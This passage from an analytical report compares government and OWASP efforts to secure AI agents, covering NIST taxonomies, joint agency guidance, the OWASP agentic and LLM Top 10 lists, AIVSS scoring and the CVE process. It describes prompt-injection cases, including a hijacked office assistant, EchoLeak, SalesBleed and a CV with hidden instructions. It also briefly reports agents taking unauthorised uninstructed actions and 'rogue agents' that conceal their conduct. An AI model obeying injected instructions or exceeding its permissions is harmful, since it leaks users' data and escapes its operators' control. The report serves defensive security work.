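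These categories overlap. The notice groups data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data, with prompt injection as an attack through hostile data. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary released four days later, uses data poisoning as its example of an insecure model. Both classifications make sense because the attack starts with data and results in an insecure model, but anyone counting incidents by category would have to choose one.

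CAISI also limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It did not want general information on chatbots, or on systems that look up documents to answer questions but do not act autonomously. This kept the request manageable, but EchoLeak shows that a product can leak data while doing little more than answering a question. The request also was not focused on ordinary software flaws, such as faulty login checks.

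### Perplexity's response

NIST promised to publish unredacted all relevant comments it received by March 9, 2026. Perplexity's response, by Li and colleagues, draws on the company's experience running agents for what it describes as millions of users and thousands of businesses.

One argument is that existing security mechanisms assume a human user. Desktop systems give people enough access to do serious damage, which is tolerable because most users mean well, fear of getting caught deters many others, and people work slowly. Browsers isolate websites from one another and let the user decide when to move data between them. Agents act at machine speed and increasingly make those decisions themselves.

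Li and colleagues also compare prompts to program code, since a prompt can determine which tools an agent calls. On this view, a shared skill is a kind of code library. But text generated while the agent runs can become the next prompt, so nobody can read the whole program in advance. They conclude that designers need to adapt even the principle of least privilege to agents.

The attack surface also depends on where the agent runs. A cloud service adds network connections that an attacker can target. Running the agent on a company's own machines removes some of these but makes insiders and configuration mistakes a bigger concern.

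Perplexity recommends defending agents in layers, starting with filters and model training, then a sandbox that confines whatever the agent runs, and finally fixed rules in ordinary code for actions with serious consequences. It also asks for benchmarks whose attacks adapt to the defence, better models of how one agent may delegate authority to another, and guidance on systems with several agents. These requests are sensible, but they also suit Perplexity as a supplier, because none would by itself oblige the company to do anything.

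In their response, Li and colleagues challenge the scope of CAISI's request, using the one-click OpenClaw flaw to argue that a security analysis must include the software and connections that people build around agents. A company that looked only for the novel risks in CAISI's notice would miss such flaws.

### What NIST has finished since

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it includes work on standards that let agents from different suppliers work together, and on methods for testing agents' performance, resilience and security. The initiative is a programme of work, not a standard that companies can comply with.

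NIST has also worked on agent identity. A service that receives a request from an agent has to identify the agent, verify that identity, and decide what the agent may do. The shared account in the warehouse example fails at the last step because the file server receives no information about which employee asked. Two NIST blog posts address agent identity: *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which argues for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

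NIST's work on security controls could have more practical effect than a taxonomy. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of controls, such as access restrictions and logging, and US federal agencies must use it for their own systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. Unlike a taxonomy, an overlay for agents could specify which controls an agency's office assistant needs.

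NIST proposed two such overlays in August 2025, one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. By October 2026, its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only the original concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. The page title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with it.

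NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did finish one document on agents in October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents, including checking that monitoring works, verifying containment before an agent resumes, and notifying the government.

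The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. Actions directed by an attacker don't count as uninstructed, so a hijacking is not a control incident. The 19 unauthorised actions during the UK institute's test in July probably would count as control incidents, because nobody had planted a hostile task. The practices may also help companies that deploy such agents, but they don't include advice on hostile emails.

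A new edition of the taxonomy should fill part of that gap. NIST published a draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on November 9. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them, and includes a new index of these attacks.

| NIST work | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI 100-2 taxonomy | Final since March 2025 |
| New edition of the taxonomy | Draft, open for comment until December 18 |
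| Request for information on agents | Closed on March 9 |
| Agent identity | Two blog posts, in August and October |
| Control overlays for agents | Planned, with no draft listed |
| Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026 |

### Whether prompt injection resembles SQL injection

Vassilev and colleagues compare the mixing of data and instructions in a model's prompt to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C calls that comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. They agree that this mixing is the cause of prompt injection but disagree about what the comparison leads developers to expect.

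David C argues that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as parameterised queries, though web developers used to them may expect one. A developer who buys a product that claims to "stop" prompt injection might think the problem is solved and connect the model to powerful tools. David C instead recommends treating a successful injection as giving the attacker direct access to whatever tools the model can call. An organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

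The article also recommends keeping detailed logs of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. Repeated attempts greatly help attackers in hijacking tests, but the failed calls could also alert the defender. Logging helps only if somebody reads the logs, and some of the relevant activity may happen on the supplier's servers, as ShadowLeak showed.

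David C still draws a lesson from the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, by which time a large share of websites used databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after about a decade of breaches. He worries that companies are now building language models into most of their applications with just as little understanding of the risks.

Models have become much harder to hijack since the article appeared, at least in suppliers' tests. This is consistent with the article, because David C expected training and other measures to reduce the risk without removing it. His disagreement with NIST makes little practical difference. Both recommend designing a system on the assumption that some injections will work, and a developer who followed the rest of NIST's report would not be misled by its one comparison with SQL.

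### The joint guidance of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, six security agencies, including the NCSC, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

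NIST's taxonomy starts from what an attacker wants and can reach. The joint guidance is closer to a list of mistakes an organisation can make when deploying an agent. It would put the stolen contract under privilege, because the assistant could read confidential files and send messages outside the company, and also under behaviour, which includes prompt injection. An administrator could remove one of those permissions even though they can't change the attacker's goals.

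The agencies illustrate most of the risks with invented cases. In one, a company gives an agent write access to whole file systems so that it can install security updates. An insider without special privileges asks the agent, in a single request, to install an update and delete firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks who is asking. This is an example of the confused deputy problem that Hardy described.

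In another case, the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only when the agent starts. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component from another supplier, the agent can still use account functions that should have needed fresh approval for each request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The remedy is to check permissions at every call and keep the agents' environments separate, which slows the system somewhat but requires no new research.

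The agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing security programmes, not as a separate discipline. This advice is closer to Perplexity's point about OpenClaw than to CAISI's focus on novel risks, but it doesn't conflict with that focus. CAISI was looking for gaps in knowledge, while a company has to deal with old flaws as well as new ones.

The agencies say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be dropped before automating it.

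This advice is hard to reconcile with how people use agents. The same guidance opens with the observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An office assistant that reads supplier contracts handles sensitive data, as does almost any agent with access to a manager's mailbox. A company that followed the advice literally would have to disable much of the functionality it bought the assistant for. The advice is still useful as a default, because anyone who wants to give an agent more access has to justify it. But many organisations already give agents more access than this, and the guidance on permissions and separation will be more useful to them.

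### Europe, Singapore and the question of force

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published its *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* in 2023, before agents were in wide use. The framework starts with ordinary security and adds practices specific to AI, then to particular industries. In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency opened a consultation on adding an addendum about agents to its guidelines on securing AI systems. Both the framework and the guidelines are voluntary.

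The American and joint documents are also not legally binding. Vassilev and colleagues state that their report creates no legal requirement and gives companies no defence against liability. NIST intended to use the answers to CAISI's request to inform voluntary guidelines. The six agencies "strongly recommend" their measures but cannot fine a company that ignores them.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, once the act's rules for such systems apply. Most office assistants would probably not count as high-risk, but systems that screen job applicants do. David C's example of prompt injection is a CV with hidden text instructing a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The supplier of such a model would have a legal reason to deal with the problem, although the article does not specify how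 many attacks the system must withstand.

### What public bodies are good at

The strongest reason for government involvement is measurement. A supplier that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and a customer rarely has the skill or access to repeat the test. Public institutes can also hold collections of working attacks that would be risky to publish, as CAISI and its British counterpart have done since the hijacking competition.

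They can also bring competitors and foreign counterparts together. Six agencies agreed on a single text about agents, so a company that operates in all five countries doesn't have to reconcile several. CAISI could ask the whole industry the same questions and have the answers published, so that readers can compare Perplexity's claims with those of its rivals.

Governments can make voluntary guidance binding on their suppliers without a new law by including it in purchasing requirements. For example, a ministry could refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier reports how often attacks succeed after a hundred attempts, or unless the agent uses each employee's own credentials. Pillsbury expects that the AI Agent Standards Initiative could eventually influence procurement requirements, checks on suppliers and possibly supervision in regulated industries. There is currently no NIST overlay for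 agents that a federal buyer could cite in a contract.

Slowness is the obvious weakness. Twenty months passed between the 2025 taxonomy and the draft of its successor, during which the Model Context Protocol was revised several times. Some of the delay is justified, because public comment can catch mistakes and a vocabulary that changed every month would defeat its purpose. The delay in the control overlays is harder to justify, since companies are deploying agents now and need to choose controls for them.

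Official guidance also has to suit hospitals, banks and defence contractors, so it stays general. NIST says that how much risk an organisation should accept depends on the use, so it doesn't recommend a level. The joint guidance recommends that administrators limit an agent's privileges, but it doesn't establish whether a particular release of an assistant sends files to outside addresses without asking. It also doesn't rank its five groups of risks, though a small team that can fix only one thing this month would probably want a ranking.

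## How OWASP builds its lists of agent risks

Unlike the joint guidance, OWASP ranks risks. Its GenAI Security Project maintains a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and, since December 2025, a separate Top 10 for agents. A related OWASP project has designed a formula for scoring individual vulnerabilities in agents. Both lists and the formula draw on expert judgement, but incident data has a fixed weight only in the LLM list.

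### Who writes the lists

OWASP is a non-profit foundation, and people employed elsewhere do much of the work on its projects. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, works for the security company Exabeam. The three leaders of the agentic list work for the IT company Kainos, the security company Tenable and the software company SAP. OWASP (2026) reported in September that the GenAI project had passed 30,000 members, but this was its LinkedIn membership, and far fewer people contribute to the documents.

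Companies help fund the work as Gold or Silver sponsors. In September, F5 and WitnessAI joined as Gold sponsors, and Evoke Security and Mondoo joined as Silver sponsors. All four sell security products. The project also publishes a directory of commercial and open-source security tools, so some sponsors sell products in the market the directory covers.

A working group called the Agentic Security Initiative produced the agentic list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) traces the list to a guide to threats and mitigations that the group released in February 2025. The group then published guides to threat modelling, secure development and governance. After that, it circulated a public draft of the Top 10, received thousands of comments, and passed the text to a review board. The board included researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft,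 Cisco and Amazon Web Services, as well as Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy. OWASP (2025) reported over 100 contributors when it released the list on December 10, while the list's leaders wrote that there were hundreds.

The scoring project's document gives a somewhat different history, describing the Top 10 as "largely based" on the project's own list of ten core risks. Both accounts may be correct, because several people worked on both projects, including Vassilev, Del Rosario and Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity. Because of this overlap, the two OWASP lists, and to some extent NIST's taxonomy, are not independent. If all three include memory poisoning, that is weaker evidence of its importance than if three unconnected groups had identified it. The scoring document warns readers not to treat the Top 10 as "an independent external validation source".

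### The ten agentic risks

The prefix ASI in each entry's number stands for the Agentic Security Initiative.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Part of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile text replaces or alters the task that the user set | The prompt and everything that enters it |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Tool calls |
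| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with access that the task or the user should not have, for example through leaked credentials | Accounts and permissions |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker tampers with something the agent loads, such as an MCP server | Third-party components |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary-language input leads the agent to run an attacker's code | Code interpreters and command lines |
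| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or hostile text stays in storage and affects later sessions | Long-term memory and searchable documents |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An agent accepts a forged message as coming from another agent | Channels between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false signal spreads through automated systems and does more damage at each step | Links between agents and other software |
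| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | The approval step |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose and may conceal what it is doing | The model's behaviour and the monitoring around it |

The first seven entries roughly match the exposures through content, tools, memory, permissions and other agents. The last three extend beyond the attack surface because they can happen without an attacker. If an agent releases a payment because another agent misreported a contract's status, that is a cascading failure caused by an ordinary mistake. NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks, so a company that planned its defences around it alone could miss this kind of failure.

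Sotiropoulos and colleagues write in their post that the entries are "not theoretical risks", and they name an example for six of them, but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. For instance, they illustrate goal hijack with EchoLeak and rogue agents with a failure of the coding company Replit's agent. But EchoLeak has no known victims. Their example of tool misuse is Amazon Q, and if they mean the compromised release of Amazon's coding extension, its malicious code never worked. The examples show that several of these failures are technically possible in real products, which is enough to justify a warning, but they provide little evidence about which of the ten happens most often.

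The entries also overlap. When the office assistant sends the supplier contract to a stranger, the email has hijacked its goal (ASI01), and the assistant has misused its send tool (ASI02). If the assistant had access to files it didn't need, ASI03 applies as well. The compromised Amazon release would fit the supply-chain entry at least as well as it fits tool misuse.

The scoring project's comparison of the two OWASP lists shows how hard it is to separate one risk from another. It matches every agentic entry to one main core risk and at least two secondary ones. Tool misuse and unexpected code execution share one main match, and privilege abuse and rogue agents share another, so only eight of the ten core risks are main matches. The other two appear only as secondary matches: untraceability, where missing records prevent investigators from reconstructing what an agent did, and insecure interaction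 with critical systems such as a water plant. The project describes a rogue agent as the result of failures in access control, traceability and the enforcement of goals, rather than as a separate vulnerability.

Overlap between headings does little harm in a checklist, since a team that considers the same email under two headings loses only a few minutes. It causes more trouble in statistics, because an analyst who counted the stolen contract once under each heading would turn one incident into two or three, and one who had to pick a single heading could reasonably pick any of them.

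### Incident data in the 2026 LLM list

The Top 10 for LLM Applications is the older list, and OWASP published its third version in August 2026. It covers models used as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers models that can call tools, keep memories and trigger actions in other systems. An office assistant fits both descriptions, so its developers need both lists.

Earlier versions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 version, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, the project built classifiers to read the records and used them to identify 6,639 with enough detail to sort, leaving out about 14%.

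Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells application security testing, explains that the project combined the two sources by giving the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. It also describes how each entry's rank and scope changed.

| Entry in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Now covers instructions in images, audio and video, and those that persist in memory |
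| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | None noted |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Now refers readers to the agentic list |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | Includes misplaced trust in model files and other artifacts |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | Now includes tampering through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Shifts from service outages to requests that cost the victim far more than the attacker |
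| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Now covers wrong answers that lead to wrong actions |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | 8 | Renamed from System Prompt Leakage, and now covers tool descriptions and other hidden text |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | None |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Now covers output that a terminal interprets as control codes, and chat windows that fetch outside resources |

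Excessive agency means an application gives a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. This entry rose from sixth to third, which Invicti calls the biggest climb, although unbounded consumption rose four places. The rise of excessive agency has better support than most of the changes in the table because practitioners' views matched the incident data more clearly than they did for the other entries that moved.

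The scope changes make the ranks hard to compare between years, because any trend partly reflects the project's edits to its categories. Improper output handling fell five places even though its definition was broadened. Hidden context exposure fell from seventh to eighth, but the category ranked eighth is broader than the one ranked seventh, since it now covers tool descriptions and retrieved company policies as well as the developer's standing instructions.

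### When the vote and the incidents disagree

Practitioners again voted prompt injection the most serious risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. It is unclear how the weights could have left it in first place.

The published order must depend on something besides the weighted average of the two sets of ranks, in which lower numbers mean greater risk. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident data, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti writes that the two sources fully agreed about sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place instead of prompt injection. Prompt injection may have won the vote by a margin wide enough to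 outweigh the incident data, or the project's leaders may have discounted its low incident count.

OWASP discounts the low count of injection exploits because of what it calls a defence effect: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count reflects defensive effort and understates the underlying danger.

The argument is reasonable, but other causes would produce the same low count. SalesBleed has no CVE identifier, so a collection drawn largely from vulnerability databases could miss flaws like it. A victim may never notice that an agent leaked something. A classifier may also file an injection such as EchoLeak under its consequence, data disclosure. To show that defence explains the count, OWASP would need figures for attempted attacks as well as successful ones. The hijacking competition offers separate support for the vote, because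 participants broke every model they attacked, but it measured what skilled people can do rather than what criminals are doing.

By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. This was the widest gap on the list, and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. With agents, a wrong answer can also lead to a wrong action before anyone reads it. Practitioners who still picture a chatbot user reading an answer may well underrate this risk.

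The choice of databases may also explain part of the gap. A database of AI harms is a natural place to record false answers that hurt somebody, whereas a vulnerability database records flaws in products and would usually have no entry for a chatbot that gave bad advice. The rank of misinformation in the combined data therefore depends on how many records came from each kind of database. The two kinds also count differently, since a vulnerability database typically has one record per flaw, however many customers the flaw affected.

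Classifier errors add more uncertainty. If false alarms were as common as in Kraishan's scan of MCP servers, they could move a category several places in the ranking when counts were close.

Despite these problems, the incident data improved the list. It gave practitioners a reason to reconsider misinformation, which many had apparently dismissed, and supported their concern about excessive agency. Giving the data only a quarter of the weight was sensible for a first attempt with records that nobody had gathered for this purpose.

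### Scoring one vulnerability

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is OWASP's attempt to measure how serious a particular flaw in a company's own agent is, which a ranked list cannot do. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

AIVSS starts from a base score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. AIVSS requires CVSS 4.0, which scores harm to connected systems separately from harm to the vulnerable system. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1). OWASP reasons that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent with more freedom, access and memory.

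In one OWASP example, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal. The assistant ends up giving inaccurate results without triggering any monitoring.

| Feature | What earns a full point | Rating in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on production systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive planning and tool use | 1 |
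| Context | Bases decisions on a wide range of signals from its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely and guardrails are weak | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps memories across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' systems | 0 |
| Multi-agent interaction | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
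| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code | 1 |

The ratings add up to 6.5. Two more inputs complete the formula:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS base score and *F* is the sum of the ten ratings. *T* is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 if existing protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and validated.

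In the example, the base score is 2.1 because the attack is difficult and does little damage. That is 7.9 below 10, and the agent's features add 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, the total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and moves the flaw from Low to High on the usual severity scale.

Most of that score comes from the agent's design, so OWASP concludes that patching the flaw will achieve less than reducing the agent's autonomy, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. The ten ratings are useful because they give a developer specific things to change, whereas the CVSS score alone would have made the problem look like it could wait.

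A half-point disagreement over one factor could change the assistant's severity level. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". But the scoring guide reserves the full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. It gives half a point to an agent that can change only its own instructions or configuration. A second assessor could reasonably choose half a point here. *F* would then be 6.0 and the score 6.7, which would lower the severity level to Medium. This matters because OWASP tells users to act on the level and ignore small differences within it.

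The mitigation factor has an even larger effect. Because it multiplies the whole score, a flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7 and can't rate higher than Medium. OWASP's example of tool misuse, in which an attacker takes over an agent that can run code, has a base score of 9.4 and a final score of 9.9. With strong mitigation it would score 6.6, well below its base score, even though OWASP describes the base score as a floor. A team under pressure to release a product has an incentive to call its protections strong, though OWASP requires evidence for that rating and assumes by default that protections are weak.

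OWASP calls the 0.67 a "provisional anchor" that it will adjust as organisations report their experience. It also warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the distance between 5 and 6 may not equal the distance between 9 and 10. The same objection applies to the formula itself, which adds ten ratings as if half a point for memory counted as much as half a point for access to powerful tools.

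Version 0.8 of AIVSS reports no trial in which several assessors scored the same flaws independently, the usual way to test whether a scoring system gives consistent results. It therefore offers no evidence that two companies would give the same flaw the same score. Assessors already disagree over base scores, as Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak, and AIVSS adds ten more ratings on which they could differ.

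OWASP surveyed contributors in December 2025 about the relative severity of its ten core risks. The highest and lowest average ratings differed by only 31% of the available range. OWASP treats this as support for the design, since it suggests that the risks depend heavily on one another. It could equally mean that the contributors had no strong shared view of which risks were worse. The survey also doesn't test the formula, because nobody had to score a specific flaw.

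### Criticisms of the rankings

The same risk appears in very different positions across OWASP's documents. Goal hijacking is first on the agentic list. Its nearest equivalent is last on the scoring project's list, although OWASP says that list follows experts' judgment of severity, from highest to lowest. Contributors to the December survey placed it near the top. It also has the lowest of the ten worked scores, but that score is for one fairly harmless scenario, and a hijacked agent with access to confidential files would score much higher.

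Most of the people who made these rankings were experts in the same field, and some worked on more than one ranking. Their orders still differ widely, which suggests that a reader should give little weight to whether a risk is third or sixth. Of the ten worked AIVSS examples, three rate Critical on their base scores, and seven do after the agent's features are added. A company that used AIVSS to decide what to fix first might therefore find most of its list in the top category.

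Even a stable order would not measure how often each failure happens. Votes reflect what practitioners worry about, which depends on a mix of likelihood, damage and familiarity. The incident data covers only what reached certain databases. A company cannot tell from prompt injection's first-place rank how often agents leak data through email, and dividing a security budget in proportion to the ranks would be a mistake.

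Security vendors' involvement is also a concern. Bargury sat on the agentic list's review board, helps lead the scoring project, and runs technology at a company that sells security for agents. When OWASP announced the 2026 LLM list, he welcomed the rise of excessive agency on it and said it "tells enterprises where to start". The company HUMAN responded to the agentic list by saying it had been preparing the industry for these threats, then promoted its own product.

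This doesn't show that vendors distorted the lists. Many of the people who know most about attacks on agents work for them; Zenity's researchers, for example, found SalesBleed. For excessive agency, the incident data also matched the experts' judgment. But a vendor has more to gain from a risk a product can address than from one a customer can remove by switching off a feature. OWASP could help readers judge the effect of this incentive by publishing the votes of vendors, customers and independent researchers separately.

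Much of this criticism does not undermine OWASP's stated aims, which are modest. It presents the agentic list as "a clear starting point" for reducing risk, which requires naming the main problems and suggesting what to do about them, but not giving exact frequencies. Shared labels are also useful. For example, a customer can ask a supplier what it does about ASI06 and expect the supplier to know that the question concerns memory.

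OWASP's other advantage is speed. The Agentic Security Initiative went from its first threat guide to a finished Top 10 in ten months, half the time NIST needed to draft a new edition of its taxonomy. Developers who were connecting agents to company mailboxes in early 2026 had the OWASP list to work from. Working this fast meant ranking the risks based on few confirmed incidents, which is acceptable as long as readers use the list mainly as a checklist.

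A company's own system is a better guide to priorities than the published order. A firm with a single agent and no long-term memory can spend little time on ASI06 and ASI07. Improper output handling is tenth and last on the LLM list, but a company whose agent displays images from the web may need to fix it first. The entry now includes chat windows that fetch outside resources, which is one of the ways SalesBleed could send customer data to an attacker.

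## How a flaw in an agent product becomes a CVE record

OWASP's lists rank kinds of failure, but a company that runs an office assistant also needs to know whether its particular release has a known flaw. A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2024-3303, lets everyone dealing with a flaw confirm that they mean the same one, which descriptions do less reliably. GitLab (2025), which runs a platform where developers store and discuss code, headed its advisory on that flaw "Exfiltrate content from private issues using Prompt Injection", while the CVE Program's public record is titled *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025). Without the shared identifier, a reader could easily think the two titles referred to different flaws.

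### Who runs the CVE Program

A board approves the program's rules and sets its direction. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August list members from US government agencies, MITRE, Microsoft, Red Hat, GitHub and Broadcom, so suppliers help write the rules for recording flaws in their own products. MITRE is also the Secretariat, which maintains the program's infrastructure and supports the board.

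CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) do most of the daily work of assigning identifiers and publishing records, each within an agreed scope. The CVE Program arranges these organisations in a hierarchy.

| Role | What it does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Level Root | Manages one branch of the hierarchy and reports to the board | CISA and MITRE |
| Root | Recruits, trains and supervises CNAs | Google, Red Hat, Thales, INCIBE in Spain, JPCERT/CC in Japan, ENISA in the EU, and CISA's group for industrial control systems |
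| CNA | Assigns identifiers and publishes records | Suppliers such as GitLab, research firms, national response teams and others |
| CNA of last resort | Handles flaws that no other CNA covers or will take | MITRE, Red Hat and CISA's industrial control group |

ENISA says it became a Root in 2025 and had 20 CNAs under it by August 2026, eight of them transferred from MITRE. It hopes to become the third Top-Level Root in 2026 or early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*. Until then, the only Top-Level Roots in a system used worldwide are a US agency and a non-profit that the agency pays.

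That dependence caused a scare in April 2025, when MITRE's contract was about to expire. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months (The Record, *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*). Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration, although a MITRE vice president thanked CISA for finding "incremental funding". The announcement of a new CVE Foundation, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025), cited board members' long-standing worries about relying on a single government sponsor.

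In January 2026 the board was told there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article on longform.social. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. This would make another lapse less likely, but it would also tie the program more closely to one government.

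### From discovery to a reserved identifier

CNAs work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Version 4.2.0 took effect on August 25, 2026, replacing version 4.1.0 of May 2025. In these rules "must" means mandatory and "should" means recommended, so how firm some deadlines are depends on which word is used.

Suppose a researcher discovers that release 4.1 of the office assistant sends files to outside addresses without asking the employee. She needs evidence that others can check, including the release number and what the assistant did. This evidence can be harder to get for an agent than for ordinary software, because the same email may trigger the flaw on one run and not on the next. Someone else may also find the flaw in the same week and request an identifier from a different CNA. The board discussed duplicate findings and credit in August 2026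 because AI tools now help people look for vulnerabilities.

She then reports the flaw privately to the supplier. The CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy, but suppliers and researchers commonly agree on a period of secrecy while the supplier prepares a fix. The supplier may not answer, or it may accept reports only from people who sign away their right to publish. Version 4.2.0 addresses the second problem by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A CNA that fails to do so loses its right to handle the request first.

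Next, a CNA has to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, which requires reasonable evidence of a flaw with some effect on security. The supplier might reply that sending without asking is the default and that the manual explains it. Under the current rules, CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation or produces surprising security behaviour, but they may exclude defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, so the rules could support either side. A CNA that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem under one name. Whether a model's own behaviour qualifies as a vulnerability is a separate dispute.

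The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, has the right of first refusal to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or fails to answer within 72 hours, a Root must examine the case. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A public flaw could therefore wait about six days for an identifier even if everyone met the deadlines.

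For a flaw that is still private, the rules require only a timely response. If the supplier's CNA denies that there is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. If it agrees that there is one but chooses not to assign an identifier, the researcher can go to a CNA of last resort without opening a dispute, which is another change in version 4.2.0.

Many small suppliers, such as a hobbyist who publishes an MCP server, are not CNAs. MITRE then prefers the supplier to request the identifier, but will accept a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached. The finder must identify the affected product, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and not a duplicate. MITRE doesn't coordinate the fix, and because it aims to cover many products, it often leaves out the severity score and weakness type.

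Suppliers are well placed to make the first decision because they have the source code and can usually judge a report fastest, but they also have an incentive to find no vulnerability in their own product. MITRE notes that some CNAs use a "bug bar", assigning identifiers only to flaws above a chosen level of risk. A finder can challenge such a decision, but a successful challenge only puts the request in MITRE's queue with all the others.

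Once a CNA accepts the flaw, it reserves an identifier and must give it to the person who reported the flaw. The year after "CVE" in the identifier may be the year of reservation, first disclosure or publication, so it does not reliably show when anyone found the flaw. A reserved identifier has no public details yet. Sometimes it appears in an advisory before its record exists, so customers can't look it up. The CVE Program has a form for reporting such cases.

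### Fix, publication and later changes

The supplier now has to find the cause and correct it, for example by requiring confirmation before release 4.2 sends a file. An identifier belongs to the vulnerability, not the fix, so a CNA should assign one even if no fix exists. If the fix is incomplete, the CNA may treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier. One supplier can therefore have more CVE records than another in the same position.

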